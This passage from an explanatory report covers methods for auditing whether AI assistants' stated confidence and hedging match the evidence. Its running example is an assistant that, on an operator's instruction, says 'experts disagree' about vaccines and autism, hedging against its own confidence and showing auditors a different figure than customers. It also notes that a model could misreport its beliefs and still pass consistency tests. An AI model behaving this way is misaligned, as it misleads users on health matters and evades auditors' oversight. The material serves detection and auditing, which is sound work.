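With too few bins, errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that the customary 15 bins underestimated the error for some models and datasets. Using too many bins leaves so few claims in each that chance alone produces gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated assistant rates ten claims at 70%, the share that turns out true will differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average. An audit made up of such bins would therefore give an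 ECE of about 0.11 even though the assistant is perfectly calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measured how this bias varies with the number of claims and bins.

Language models tend to repeat a few confidence values, which makes ECE more sensitive to the choice of bins. In *Rescaling confidence*, the measured ECE of GPT-5.2 on a standard knowledge test differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because a small shift in the boundaries moved whole clusters of answers into different bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", deliberately or not.

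Their own method sets the bins from the data. It sorts the claims by stated probability and merges neighbours wherever the share of true claims would otherwise fall as the stated probability rises. Other researchers smooth the curve instead of using bins. These methods remove the arbitrary choice of bins, but they cannot fix a more basic weakness of calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can move its ECE towards zero by giving every answer the same probability, equal to its average accuracy.

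### False balance as shrinkage

A simple model of inserted balance is a pull towards 50%. Let p be the probability the assistant would state without the operator's instruction, and let λ (lambda) be the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. With the instruction it states

q = (1 − λ)p + λ/2.

When λ is 0 nothing changes, and when λ is 1 the assistant gives every claim a probability of 50%. For a claim with p = 0.95 and a fairly strong pull of λ = 0.6, the stated probability is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 = 0.68. If 95% was right, the expected Brier score without the instruction was 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The instruction adds (0.95 − 0.68)² = 0.0729, which raises the score to about 0.120, roughly two and a half times the original.

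The added penalty is always λ²(p − ½)². It is largest for the most settled claims and zero for a true toss-up, so the same instruction would harm the supplement shop's answers far more than the museum's.

The formula also covers false certainty if λ can be negative. With λ = −3, an assistant that should say 60% says 90%. Its expected Brier score rises from 0.24 to 0.33, so this exaggeration worsens the score slightly more than the false balance in the example above.

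Suppose an auditor tests a model on 1,000 claims. The model gives 500 of them a 95% probability of being true and the other 500 a 5% probability, and 95% of the first group and 5% of the second are in fact true. The low-rated claims might be ones such as "the vaccine causes autism", and the high-rated claims might be their denials.

| Answers | Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
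|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction (λ = 0) | 95% and 5% | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Partial balance (λ = 0.6) | 68% and 32% | 0.0729 | 0.2025 | 0.1204 | 0.27 |
| Complete balance (λ = 1) | 50% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Partial balance worsens only the reliability term. It shrinks all the probabilities by the same rule, which cannot change their order, so the assistant still rates every well-supported claim above every poorly supported one. Resolution and AUROC therefore stay the same. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one.

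Anyone who knows λ can undo the shrinkage with p = (q − λ/2)/(1 − λ), which turns 68% back into 95%. Someone who doesn't know λ can use outcomes instead. If claims rated at 68% prove true 95% of the time, a reader can treat "68%" as 95%. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tried this kind of recalibration on models that had judged biological hypotheses. It repaired most of the miscalibration without changing the ranking, but it needed the true answers. A customer who reads one reply on a shop's website has no record of outcomes to use for recalibration.

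An assistant with complete balance says 50% to every claim. Because half the claims are true, its calibration is perfect, even though its answers convey nothing it knows about them. An auditor who measured only calibration would prefer it to the assistant with partial balance. The Brier score reveals the problem, since 0.25 is far worse than the 0.0475 scored without false balance. Auditors can also word every claim in the direction the evidence favours. If 95 out of a hundred such claims are true, an assistant that says 50% to each has a calibration error of 0.45.

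### When only some topics shrink

An operator's instruction about vaccines will not affect an assistant's answers about bridges. Suppose the assistant would give 95% to a vaccine claim and 80% to a claim about bridges, and the instruction cuts the vaccine figure to 68%. The bridge claim now appears better supported. The instruction may keep vaccine claims in the same order relative to each other, but it changes how they rank against claims on other topics.

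A single recalibration curve for the whole assistant can no longer correct the error. For example, an assistant might state 68% confidence in 400 claims. Of these, 100 are vaccine claims that the instruction lowered from an accurate 95%, and the other 300 are ordinary claims for which 68% is accurate. About 75% of the 400 claims are true. Recalibrating 68% to 75% would leave the vaccine claims 20 points too low and make the ordinary ones 7 points too high. Each topic needs its own correction, so someone has to know which topics the instruction affected.

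Averaging across topics can also hide false balance. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 claims, each worded so that the evidence favours it. The assistant is well calibrated on 900 of them. The other 100 concern a topic on which the operator wants balance, and the assistant gives each one a 50% chance of being true, although 95% of them are. The gap on that topic is 0.45, but the topic makes up only a tenth of the claims, so the overall ECE is about 0.045.

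That would look like a good result. Igoe and colleagues trained several versions of a model specifically to state accurate probabilities, and the calibration errors they report for these versions include 0.032 and 0.066, on a similar measure that doesn't use bins.

The overall Brier score is little better for detecting the instruction, because the targeted topic adds only about 0.02 to it. Ordinary differences between models are about as large. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.121. An auditor who saw a difference of 0.02 between two assistants would have no particular reason to suspect an instruction about vaccines.

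Errors on other topics can hide even more of the miscalibration. If the assistant also assigns a probability of 50% to another 100 claims on a different subject, and only 5% of those are true, then exactly half of all 200 claims are true. The two errors cancel, and the overall ECE falls to zero.

### Calibration by topic

Calibration can instead be measured separately for each topic. Hébert-Johnson and co-authors introduced a general form of this requirement, called multicalibration, in 2018. It requires calibration within each of a list of groups of claims, such as medical, legal and historical ones. The groups may overlap, so a claim about the measles vaccine can count under medicine, childhood and politically contested topics at once.

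Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They describe a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, yet perfectly calibrated overall. Their basic method searches for the combination of group and stated probability with the largest error, based on both the size of the gap and the number of claims. It replaces the stated probability for those claims with the share of them that are true, then searches again. Applied to the assistant with 100 targeted claims, the method would raise the stated probability of those claims from 50% to 95% and leave the others unchanged.

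The formal definition of multicalibration allows larger errors on smaller topics. Each group's squared calibration error can be as high as α, a tolerance the researcher picks, divided by the group's share of all claims. The targeted topic makes up a tenth of the claims and has a squared error of 0.45² = 0.2025, so the assistant fails with α = 0.01, where the limit is 0.1, but passes with α = 0.05, where the limit is 0.5. For a topic that makes up 1% of the claims, even α = 0.01 gives a limit of 1, which no error can exceed. An auditor looking for false balance on a narrow subject should therefore report the error on that subject directly rather than rely on a general certificate of multicalibration.

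A model's calibration varies a good deal between topics even without an operator. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report a signed gap, the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of well-known books. It was slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The stronger models tended to state 25% confidence on these four-option questions but guessed right more often than that. (Newer versions have since replaced the models in this test.) Underconfidence on one topic is therefore a reason to look further, but not proof that anyone inserted it.

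Topics can also be too broad for checking calibration. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a separate program that estimates how likely a language model's answers are to be right. After the program was calibrated by topic, its average estimate for computer-security answers that it rated between 70% and 80% was 76.1%, close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. They then separated these answers by the model's written reasoning. The model was right 50.0% of the time when it had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% of the time otherwise, but the program's average estimate was about 76% for both groups.

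The same could happen with a topic called "health" if an assistant were too doubtful about vaccines and too sure about diets, because the errors would cancel. Auditors have to decide how finely to divide the subject, and a hidden instruction will not always match their divisions.

### Small samples

Each division leaves fewer claims to judge by. Suppose an assistant rates ten vaccine claims at 68% and nine prove true. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 60% to 98%. This range includes 68%, so the assistant may be well calibrated on these claims. If 38 of 40 claims rated at 68% prove true, the interval runs from about 83% to 99%, and 68% is no longer plausible.

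Differences between two calibration scores need error bars too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 48 difficult science questions, using the share of repeated answers that agreed as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.41 for the larger model and 0.34 for the smaller one. The interval for the difference of 0.07 ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the test could not establish which model was better calibrated. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

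These calculations can be too optimistic when the claims depend on one another. Forty claims about one vaccine may rest on the same few studies, and if those studies are wrong, many of the claims will be wrong too. Asking one question forty times shows how much the assistant's answer varies, but it tests only one claim. In the main part of the study, where many people had asked the models overlapping questions, Ding allowed for this by also resampling whole questions instead of individual results.

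Checking many topics produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 40 topics using 95% intervals, about two will look miscalibrated even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated on all of them. Auditors usually guard against this by naming the suspect topic in advance or by retesting any surprising topic on new claims.

### Causes and missing outcomes

A poor score does not show what caused it. Igoe and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate, from related experiments, the probability that biological hypotheses were true. Both models ranked the hypotheses better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.75, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The models were seriously miscalibrated even though no operator had told them to be balanced. Their probabilities were mostly too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence,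 and many were too far from 50%, whereas false balance would put them too close to it.

A good score also doesn't rule out an operator's instruction, because lowering an overconfident model's stated confidence can improve its score. The calculation in which the Brier score rose from 0.0475 to 0.120 assumed that the model's 95% was calibrated. If only 70% of the claims given 95% confidence are true, the expected score is 0.2725, and lowering the stated confidence to 68% improves it to 0.2104.

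A baseline answer separates the effect of the instruction from the model's own faults. If the model's stated confidence is 95% without the instruction and 68% with it, then λ = (0.95 − 0.68)/(0.95 − 0.5) = 0.6. Calculating λ doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true. Outcomes are needed only to judge whether the change made the answer worse.

Users may not see the percentage that is scored. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's computed probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. A shop's AI assistant might give an auditor "95%" but tell a customer "experts disagree". Scoring the percentage would then miss the false balance in the customer's answer.

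Many disputed claims, unlike weather forecasts, never have an outcome to score against. No future event will show, for example, whether drought brought down the palace states around 1200 BC. Auditors can use a formal expert assessment instead, in which case the score measures agreement with the experts. They can also restrict the test to claims that will resolve, such as predictions about the results of studies already under way, but an assistant may treat those claims quite differently from the old controversies its operator wanted it to balance.

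## Whether wording follows confidence, and confidence follows evidence

When the supplement shop's assistant tells a customer that experts disagree about vaccines and autism, the model may be practically certain that there is no link but word its answer as if there were doubt. Or it may be unsure, because it learned little about the evidence or gives that evidence too little weight. The customer reads the same sentence either way. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare a model's wording with its confidence, and its confidence with the evidence available to it.

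### Estimating a model's confidence

The most direct estimate of a model's confidence uses the probabilities it assigns to its next token (a word or piece of a word), such as "true" or "false" after a claim. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of models that grade other models' answers, gives two reasons why this estimate is getting harder to make. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the probability of the final word may mostly reflect what they have just written. And many companies no longer show customers these probabilities, partly because they could help someone copy the model.

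Repeated sampling uses the share of answers that agree as the model's confidence, and it needs only ordinary access. But 20 samples cost 20 times as much as one, and someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Asking the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100%, takes much less work. But its reply is also generated text, so whatever shaped the original answer can shape the reply too. If an operator tells an assistant to sound balanced about vaccines, the assistant may well give a balanced-sounding percentage.

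Ding compared all three methods on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with whether the model was right was 0.31 for agreement between repeated answers, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for token probabilities. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the model was always more confident when it was right.) With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance. The model gave a usable stated confidence on only 39 of the 50.

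Research on faithful uncertainty mostly relies on repeated sampling, but the main part of Ding's study shows that a model can consistently repeat a wrong answer. Fifty-three graduate students asked three OpenAI models each question 50 times and collected 265,000 answers. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the tests, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step, but 28% of its high-agreement answers were still wrong.

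These errors were systematic. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried it. When Ding shuffled the four answer options, some of the agreement between answers turned out to depend on the options' position rather than on the science. Asking a second company's model only partly helps, since smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, so the 48% is out of date, but a model can still give a wrong answer as consistently as a correct one.

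A repeated mistake is not in itself a problem for judging faithfulness, because faithfulness doesn't require the confidence to be justified. The position effect is a bigger problem, because in that case the agreement doesn't measure confidence in the claim.

### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

People sometimes reveal what they believe by what they do. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings. They gave the models patient descriptions from four medical tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation, they asked a model for the probability that the patient had a condition. In a separate one, they gave it the same description and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

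If a model's stated probability reflects all its information relevant to a decision, the decision should provide no further information about the patient. Suppose a doctor estimates a 30% chance of heart disease for two groups of patients but treats only one group, and the treated group turns out to have the disease more often. The doctor evidently knew something that the estimate didn't reflect. Yamin and colleagues proved that this reasoning holds for a very broad class of roughly rational decision makers, whatever their preferences, so a researcher need not know how much weight the model gives to a missed diagnosis.

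All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict version of this test, but the stated probability often left out only a little information. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

Decisions should also shift as the stated probability rises, and they clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others the shift was too weak to be sure of, and in the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout's decisions on the fever cases violated the pattern.

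An auditor could adapt this to the shop's assistant by asking it in one conversation for the probability that the vaccine causes autism, and in others to advise parents or choose which of several studies to fund. An assistant that really gave the link a 50% chance should treat it as a serious risk in those other answers. If it says 50% but advises every parent to vaccinate without delay, its advice probably isn't based on that number. The auditor would still need to rule out an innocent explanation, since developers may have trained the assistant to follow official medical advice regardless of its own estimate.

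Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Yamin and colleagues note that further training could lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. An operator's instruction that changed the model's decisions along with its stated probabilities would be just as hard to catch.

### Turning hedges into numbers

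Most users never see a percentage, so researchers also need to measure the doubt expressed in ordinary sentences. The simplest method is to count terms from a fixed list, such as "may", "probably", "unclear" and "some experts", perhaps in proportion to the length of the answer. Anyone can inspect the list, and the same text always gets the same count.

The method can mistake confident statements for doubtful ones because a word's meaning depends on the sentence. "No serious researcher thinks this is unclear" contains the listed word "unclear" but expresses no doubt, and the "may" in "Children may have the vaccine at twelve months" gives permission. The method also misses doubt that an answer conveys by its structure. The shop's assistant could write one paragraph for the vaccine and one against it, with no hedge in either, and score as fully confident.

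A graded judge, usually another language model, reads the answer in context and rates it on a scale. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate how decisively an answer makes each of its claims, from 0 to 1. The correlation with human ratings was 0.67 on 300 short answers and 0.68 on 800 longer texts. An earlier research group's scoring set-up reached only 0.21 on the same short answers, so the judge's instructions matter a great deal. Even the better set-up accounts for less than half of the variation in how decisive people find a text.

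Model judges can also be inconsistent. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models on 14 grading tasks, choosing items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. Repeating a request or making a trivial change to it altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. In some tasks, the models judged how much an answer to a political question hedged. When they used a five-point scale, a claim that other reviewers disagreed moved the verdict by at least two points in 32% of cases, and a second model that kept arguing did so in 72%.

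An auditor has no reason to argue with the judge, so 2–9% is the more relevant figure for everyday use. But the choice of judge could matter a lot for borderline answers. Under six kinds of pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% of its verdicts on the five-point hedging task and GPT-5 kept 24%. *Jagged Judges* found that disagreement within a panel of models, before any pressure, was the best easily obtained sign that a verdict would change. So it makes sense to use several judges and have people review the answers the judges disagree on. A five-point scale may also be too coarse to register a small shift.

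### Personal doubt and divided experts

Word lists and judges can both count "I am unsure" and "experts are divided" as equal hedging, but an auditor has to check the first against the model's confidence and the second against expert opinion. For example, a model that learned little about the Bronze Age may have low confidence in a claim that historians agree on, while another may be quite confident, and correct, that historians are divided on a question.

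The difference affects how researchers score faithfulness. Liu and colleagues use a formula from earlier work. A judge splits an answer into N assertions and rates the decisiveness of each. The model then answers the same question 20 more times, and the judge checks whether each new answer supports the assertion (which counts as 1), contradicts it (0) or does neither (0.5). The average is the model's confidence in the assertion, and

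faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose the museum's assistant writes "Drought destroyed the palace states", and the judge rates its decisiveness 1. Of 20 further answers, 12 agree, four contradict it and four don't mention drought. Each answer that doesn't mention drought counts as half, so the confidence is (12 + 2)/20 = 0.7. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, so it is also 0.7. If the assistant had written "Drought probably destroyed them" and the judge had rated that 0.7, the faithfulness would have been 1.

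The shop's assistant says "Experts disagree about whether the vaccine causes autism" because its system prompt tells it to present both sides. We assume that without this instruction the model always says there is no link and that experts agree. The judge could read the sentence as a tentative claim about the vaccine or as a firm claim about experts. The 20 further answers could come from the assistant as deployed or from the same model without the instruction.

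| Assertion | Decisiveness | Further answers | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine does not cause autism | 0.5 | With the instruction | 0.5 | 1 |
| The vaccine does not cause autism | 0.5 | Without it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Experts disagree about the link | 1 | With the instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Experts disagree about the link | 1 | Without it | 0 | 0 |

If the further answers come from the assistant as deployed, the inserted doubt gets a perfect score on either reading, because the operator's instruction affects all 21 answers in the same way. An auditor therefore has to estimate confidence from answers generated without the instruction, which is easy for someone who controls the system prompt but often impossible for a customer.

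### How faithful models are

Liu and colleagues score a model over a whole dataset by averaging its faithfulness so that each level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its faithfulness at each level equals its confidence, and the levels from 0 to 1 average 0.5.

The same formula penalizes uniform hedging less. If an assistant's decisiveness is always 0.5, it differs from the assistant's true confidence by 0.25 on average, so the assistant scores 0.75. An instruction to make everything sound half-settled could therefore raise the faithfulness score of a model that usually sounds too sure. To notice this, an auditor also needs to check whether the hedging changes with confidence.

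Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets, which included general knowledge, mathematics and science. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded certain when their answers to the same question varied widely. Using the best of four simple requests for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, but hedging still did not follow confidence closely. For 14 of the 16 models, the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets and requests was between −0.22 and 0.23.

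MetaFaith uses a system prompt, written by a language model, that tells the assistant it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 with a simple request to about 0.75. The hedging examples accounted for most of the gain, since they alone raised the score to between 0.68 and 0.69. Human raters preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

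GPT-4o mini scored 0.75, which is no better than the theoretical score of an assistant that hedges uniformly, so the score alone doesn't show that it hedged in the right places. The experiment does show that a system prompt can change how certain a model sounds without any change to its weights. Liu and colleagues used system prompts to make answers more faithful, but an operator can also use them to make answers less faithful.

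Better calibration did not bring better faithfulness. Liu and colleagues tested other researchers' methods for matching confidence to accuracy on four models and four datasets. Two of these methods reduced faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. A third, temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities by one factor, had mixed effects.

Training can achieve more than prompting. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families to put a confidence score on each sentence they write. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a program grades them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. Here the grade depended mostly on whether the stated confidence of each sentence matched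 how consistently the model's other answers supported that sentence. Accuracy, calibration and format also counted.

"Metacognitive feedback" adds a further step. The model predicts what share of its own confidence scores will match, and the program compares this prediction, F_pred, with the actual share, F_gold:

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)².

If an answer's faithfulness is above average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + Z. For example, if 80% of the scores in an answer match, the multiplier is 2 when the model predicted 80% and 1.75 when it predicted 30%. The training therefore favours faithful answers whose faithfulness the model predicted accurately.

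A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then replaces the numbers with suitable hedges. The table shows average scores across ten datasets on a revised version of the faithfulness measure.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith system prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
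| With metacognitive feedback, confidence in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The models trained on only 2,000 PopQA questions but improved on all ten datasets. Much larger models scored lower even with a MetaFaith prompt, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70 and GPT-5 at 0.61 (both have since been superseded). However, the larger models were far more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for the trained Llama model. A user asking whether a vaccine is safe may reasonably prefer the more accurate model, even if its hedges are less faithful.

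The training target was the consistency of the model's own answers, so Ding's warning applies. The model learns to report how consistently it would repeat a claim, which may be a poor guide to whether the claim is true.

Choosing the hedges in a separate step makes it easy to change the tone without retraining the model, but also makes it easy for an operator to insert doubt. A shop could leave the confidence scores alone and change the list of hedges so that 95% becomes "opinions differ". If the system stores its scores, an auditor can compare each one with the phrase that replaced it.

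### Following the evidence

An answer whose wording matches the model's confidence can still be wrong about how strong the evidence is. Testing this requires controlling the evidence the model sees, which is hard for famous questions because the model's training data already covers them.

Igoe and colleagues released a test for this, EDB-Bio, in October 2026. It contains about 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology: how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. An experiment has already tested each hypothesis, but the test withholds that result from the model. It provides up to 16 other results, one at a time, and after each the model outputs the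 probability that the hypothesis is true.

Some of the results come from closely related experiments, such as tests of the same drug on different cells, while others have nothing to do with the hypothesis. Biologists ranked the types of evidence by relevance so the researchers could check whether a model responds most to the most relevant results. Half of the hypotheses in each area are true, by design.

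The size of a response is easier to compare in odds than in percentages. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% means odds of 4. The weight of evidence is the change in the logarithm of the odds, here in decibans, a unit from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking:

w = 10 log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before).

Suppose a model starts at 50%, or odds of 1, and moves to 80%, or odds of 4, after reading a result. The weight it gave that result is 10 log₁₀ 4, or about 6 decibans. Another result of the same weight would multiply the odds by 4 again, to 16, which is a probability of about 94%. The second step adds 14 percentage points, compared with 30 for the first, although the evidence was equally strong, so percentages alone can make a model seem to have stopped responding to evidence.

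To find out whether the updates are the right size, Igoe and colleagues sort them into five groups, from strongly downward to strongly upward. For each group they calculate x, the average update in decibans compared with the group closest to zero. They also calculate ψ (psi), which is how much higher the odds of truth really were in that group than in the near-zero one, again in decibans. They compare only updates that started from similar probabilities, so a model's initial opinion does not distort the result. The slope

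β = Σxψ / Σx²

is then 1 if updates are the right size on average. If a model typically moves 6 decibans on results that justify only 1.8, the ratio for that group is 0.3. A β below 1 means that the model overreacts, and a β above 1 that it underreacts.

All the models overreacted to evidence. When Qwen3, an open model, answered without writing out its reasoning, its slope (β) was 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. Part of the measured overreaction is random variation, because a model may give slightly different probabilities each time it is asked, which lowers β.

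On average, the models raised their probabilities after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones in the two areas that had both kinds. But they did not consistently weight evidence by its relevance. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave broad summaries of a drug's effects more weight than specific measurements that the biologists considered more relevant.

### Why the frontier models scored so poorly

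The frontier models had Brier scores of 0.277 (Claude Opus 5) and 0.288 (GPT-5.6 Sol), no better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This was mainly because most of their probabilities were too low.

One likely reason is that true hypotheses are more common in the test than in ordinary biology. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements showed a significant effect, and the cells needed the gene in about 10% of the gene–cell pairs. A model that assigns low probabilities to such hypotheses would be right about biology in general, but its probabilities would be too low for a test in which half of the hypotheses are true. The genetics questions fit this explanation. They come from a catalogue of associations that researchers had already found, so true hypotheses are plentiful, and Claude Opus 5 scored a respectable 0.202 on them.

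It can't be the whole explanation, though. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the ranking got worse.

Training Qwen3 with the Brier score as its reward helped much more. The model's Brier score fell from 0.334 to 0.193, and its slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89, close enough to 1 that the remaining gap could be chance. Another version, trained with the logarithmic score to output a probability directly instead of writing one, had a better Brier score of 0.177. But its slope was only 0.41, so a model can give good final probabilities and still react too strongly to each piece of evidence.

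When the researchers left one subject out of the training, the model kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration on that subject, but none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. It had apparently learned what range of probabilities to use, which is easier when half of the hypotheses in every subject are true. This suggests that calibration training on other subjects might correct an assistant's tone when it answers questions about vaccines, but would not replace knowledge of vaccines.

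### What inserted balance would look like

An instruction to give both sides should have a recognisable effect on the results of this kind of test. A simple model treats false balance as a pull towards 50%, here with a strength λ of 0.6. Suppose that without the instruction, strong evidence raises an assistant's confidence from 50% to 95%, then 99%, then 99.9%.

| Probability without the instruction | Probability with it | Weight of the latest evidence without it | Weight with it |
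|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 95% | 68% | 12.8 decibans | 3.3 decibans |
| 99% | 69.6% | 7.2 decibans | 0.3 decibans |
| 99.9% | 69.96% | 10.0 decibans | 0.07 decibans |

The stated probability can never pass 70%, however strong the evidence. An assistant that was merely sceptical to begin with might start at 10%, but each new result would move its odds by the full amount, and enough good studies would bring it close to certainty. Revealing the evidence in steps can therefore distinguish a cautious starting point from a limit on what the assistant will say, which a single answer cannot do.

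The slope β would rise, because the assistant's updates would be smaller than the evidence justifies. But a β above 1 is not a reliable sign of such an instruction by itself. Ordinary models overreact, so an instruction that cut every update to a quarter of its size would move a model's β from 0.25 to 1, which would look like an improvement on this measure. An auditor also needs the slope for the same model without the instruction, for comparison.

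If the assistant says 50% whatever it reads, all its updates are zero. Igoe and colleagues exclude zero updates when they calculate β, so the auditor should measure total movement towards the truth instead. Claude Opus 5 moved the least of the models tested, by an average of 1.4 decibans after all 16 results, equivalent to going from 50% to 58%, although nobody had told it to be balanced. Much of the evidence was irrelevant or inconclusive, so a small movement was partly appropriate. An auditor would need a baseline for comparison to show that an instruction had made the movement smaller.

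An assistant may have other innocent reasons for not changing its answer. It may distrust a study that a user pasted into the conversation, or may have already taken it into account. Someone who has read the large studies of the measles vaccine should barely change their view on seeing one of them again. Recent or little-known results would make a fairer test, as would fictional studies if the assistant agrees to treat them as real. The same test can also reveal false certainty, as when an assistant stays 99% confident while strong contrary evidence accumulates.

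This test is so far only a proposal. Igoe and colleagues used short, structured summaries of experiments and hypotheses that few people outside laboratories have opinions about. They did not study publicly contested claims, and they did not give any model an operator instruction to present both sides. Models may handle evidence differently on subjects such as vaccines or climate change, where their training probably included a lot of argument and specific lessons in how to answer.

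## Comparing answers with what experts conclude

When a disputed question has no outcome to score against, an auditor can compare an assistant's answers with specialists' judgements. Some groups publish graded judgements, which are convenient benchmarks if the auditor knows what the grades mean.

### What the expert scales measure

The IPCC's 2010 guidance defines two scales for expressing uncertainty in its climate reports. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how much specialists agree. Likelihood expresses probability in words, so that "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%.

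The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales can appear in the same sentence. In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C, a range it called "likely" with "high confidence". "Likely" means a 66% to 100% probability that the true figure lies in the range, so an auditor can check whether an assistant's stated probability falls within those bounds. "High confidence" describes the evidence behind the estimate. In its guidance, the IPCC warns against reading confidence levels as probabilities, so an auditor shouldn't turn "high confidence" into 80% and calculate a Brier score from it.

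The US National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires, has a similar confidence scale. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) gave models a summary of it. "Very high" confidence requires strong evidence and high consensus, while "medium" covers claims with suggestive evidence and "competing schools of thought". On this scale, "experts disagree" fairly describes a medium-confidence claim but is false balance when applied to a very-high-confidence one.

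The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has classified more than 1,000 substances and other exposures since 1971. Group 1 is for things that cause cancer in humans, 2A for those that probably do and 2B for those that possibly do. Group 3 means the evidence doesn't allow a classification, not that something is safe.

These groups reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which also includes tobacco smoking, although smoking causes far more cancer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) attributes the widespread alarm that followed largely to confusion between strength of evidence and size of risk. If asked whether bacon causes cancer, an assistant should say confidently that it can and explain that the added risk is much smaller than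 for smoking. An auditor could easily mistake that explanation for unwarranted hedging.

Surveys count individual opinions instead of asking a committee for one agreed rating. The panel of economists that Koehler used in his experiments was nearly unanimous on a carbon tax and evenly split on the minimum wage, so it can reveal both settled and open questions. But some survey questions mix facts with values. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compared language models' votes on policy proposals with expert consensus on five topics, including free trade. Economists can estimate how free trade affects prices and jobs, but not whether the trade-off is worth it.

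### Why 97% agreement is not a probability of 0.97

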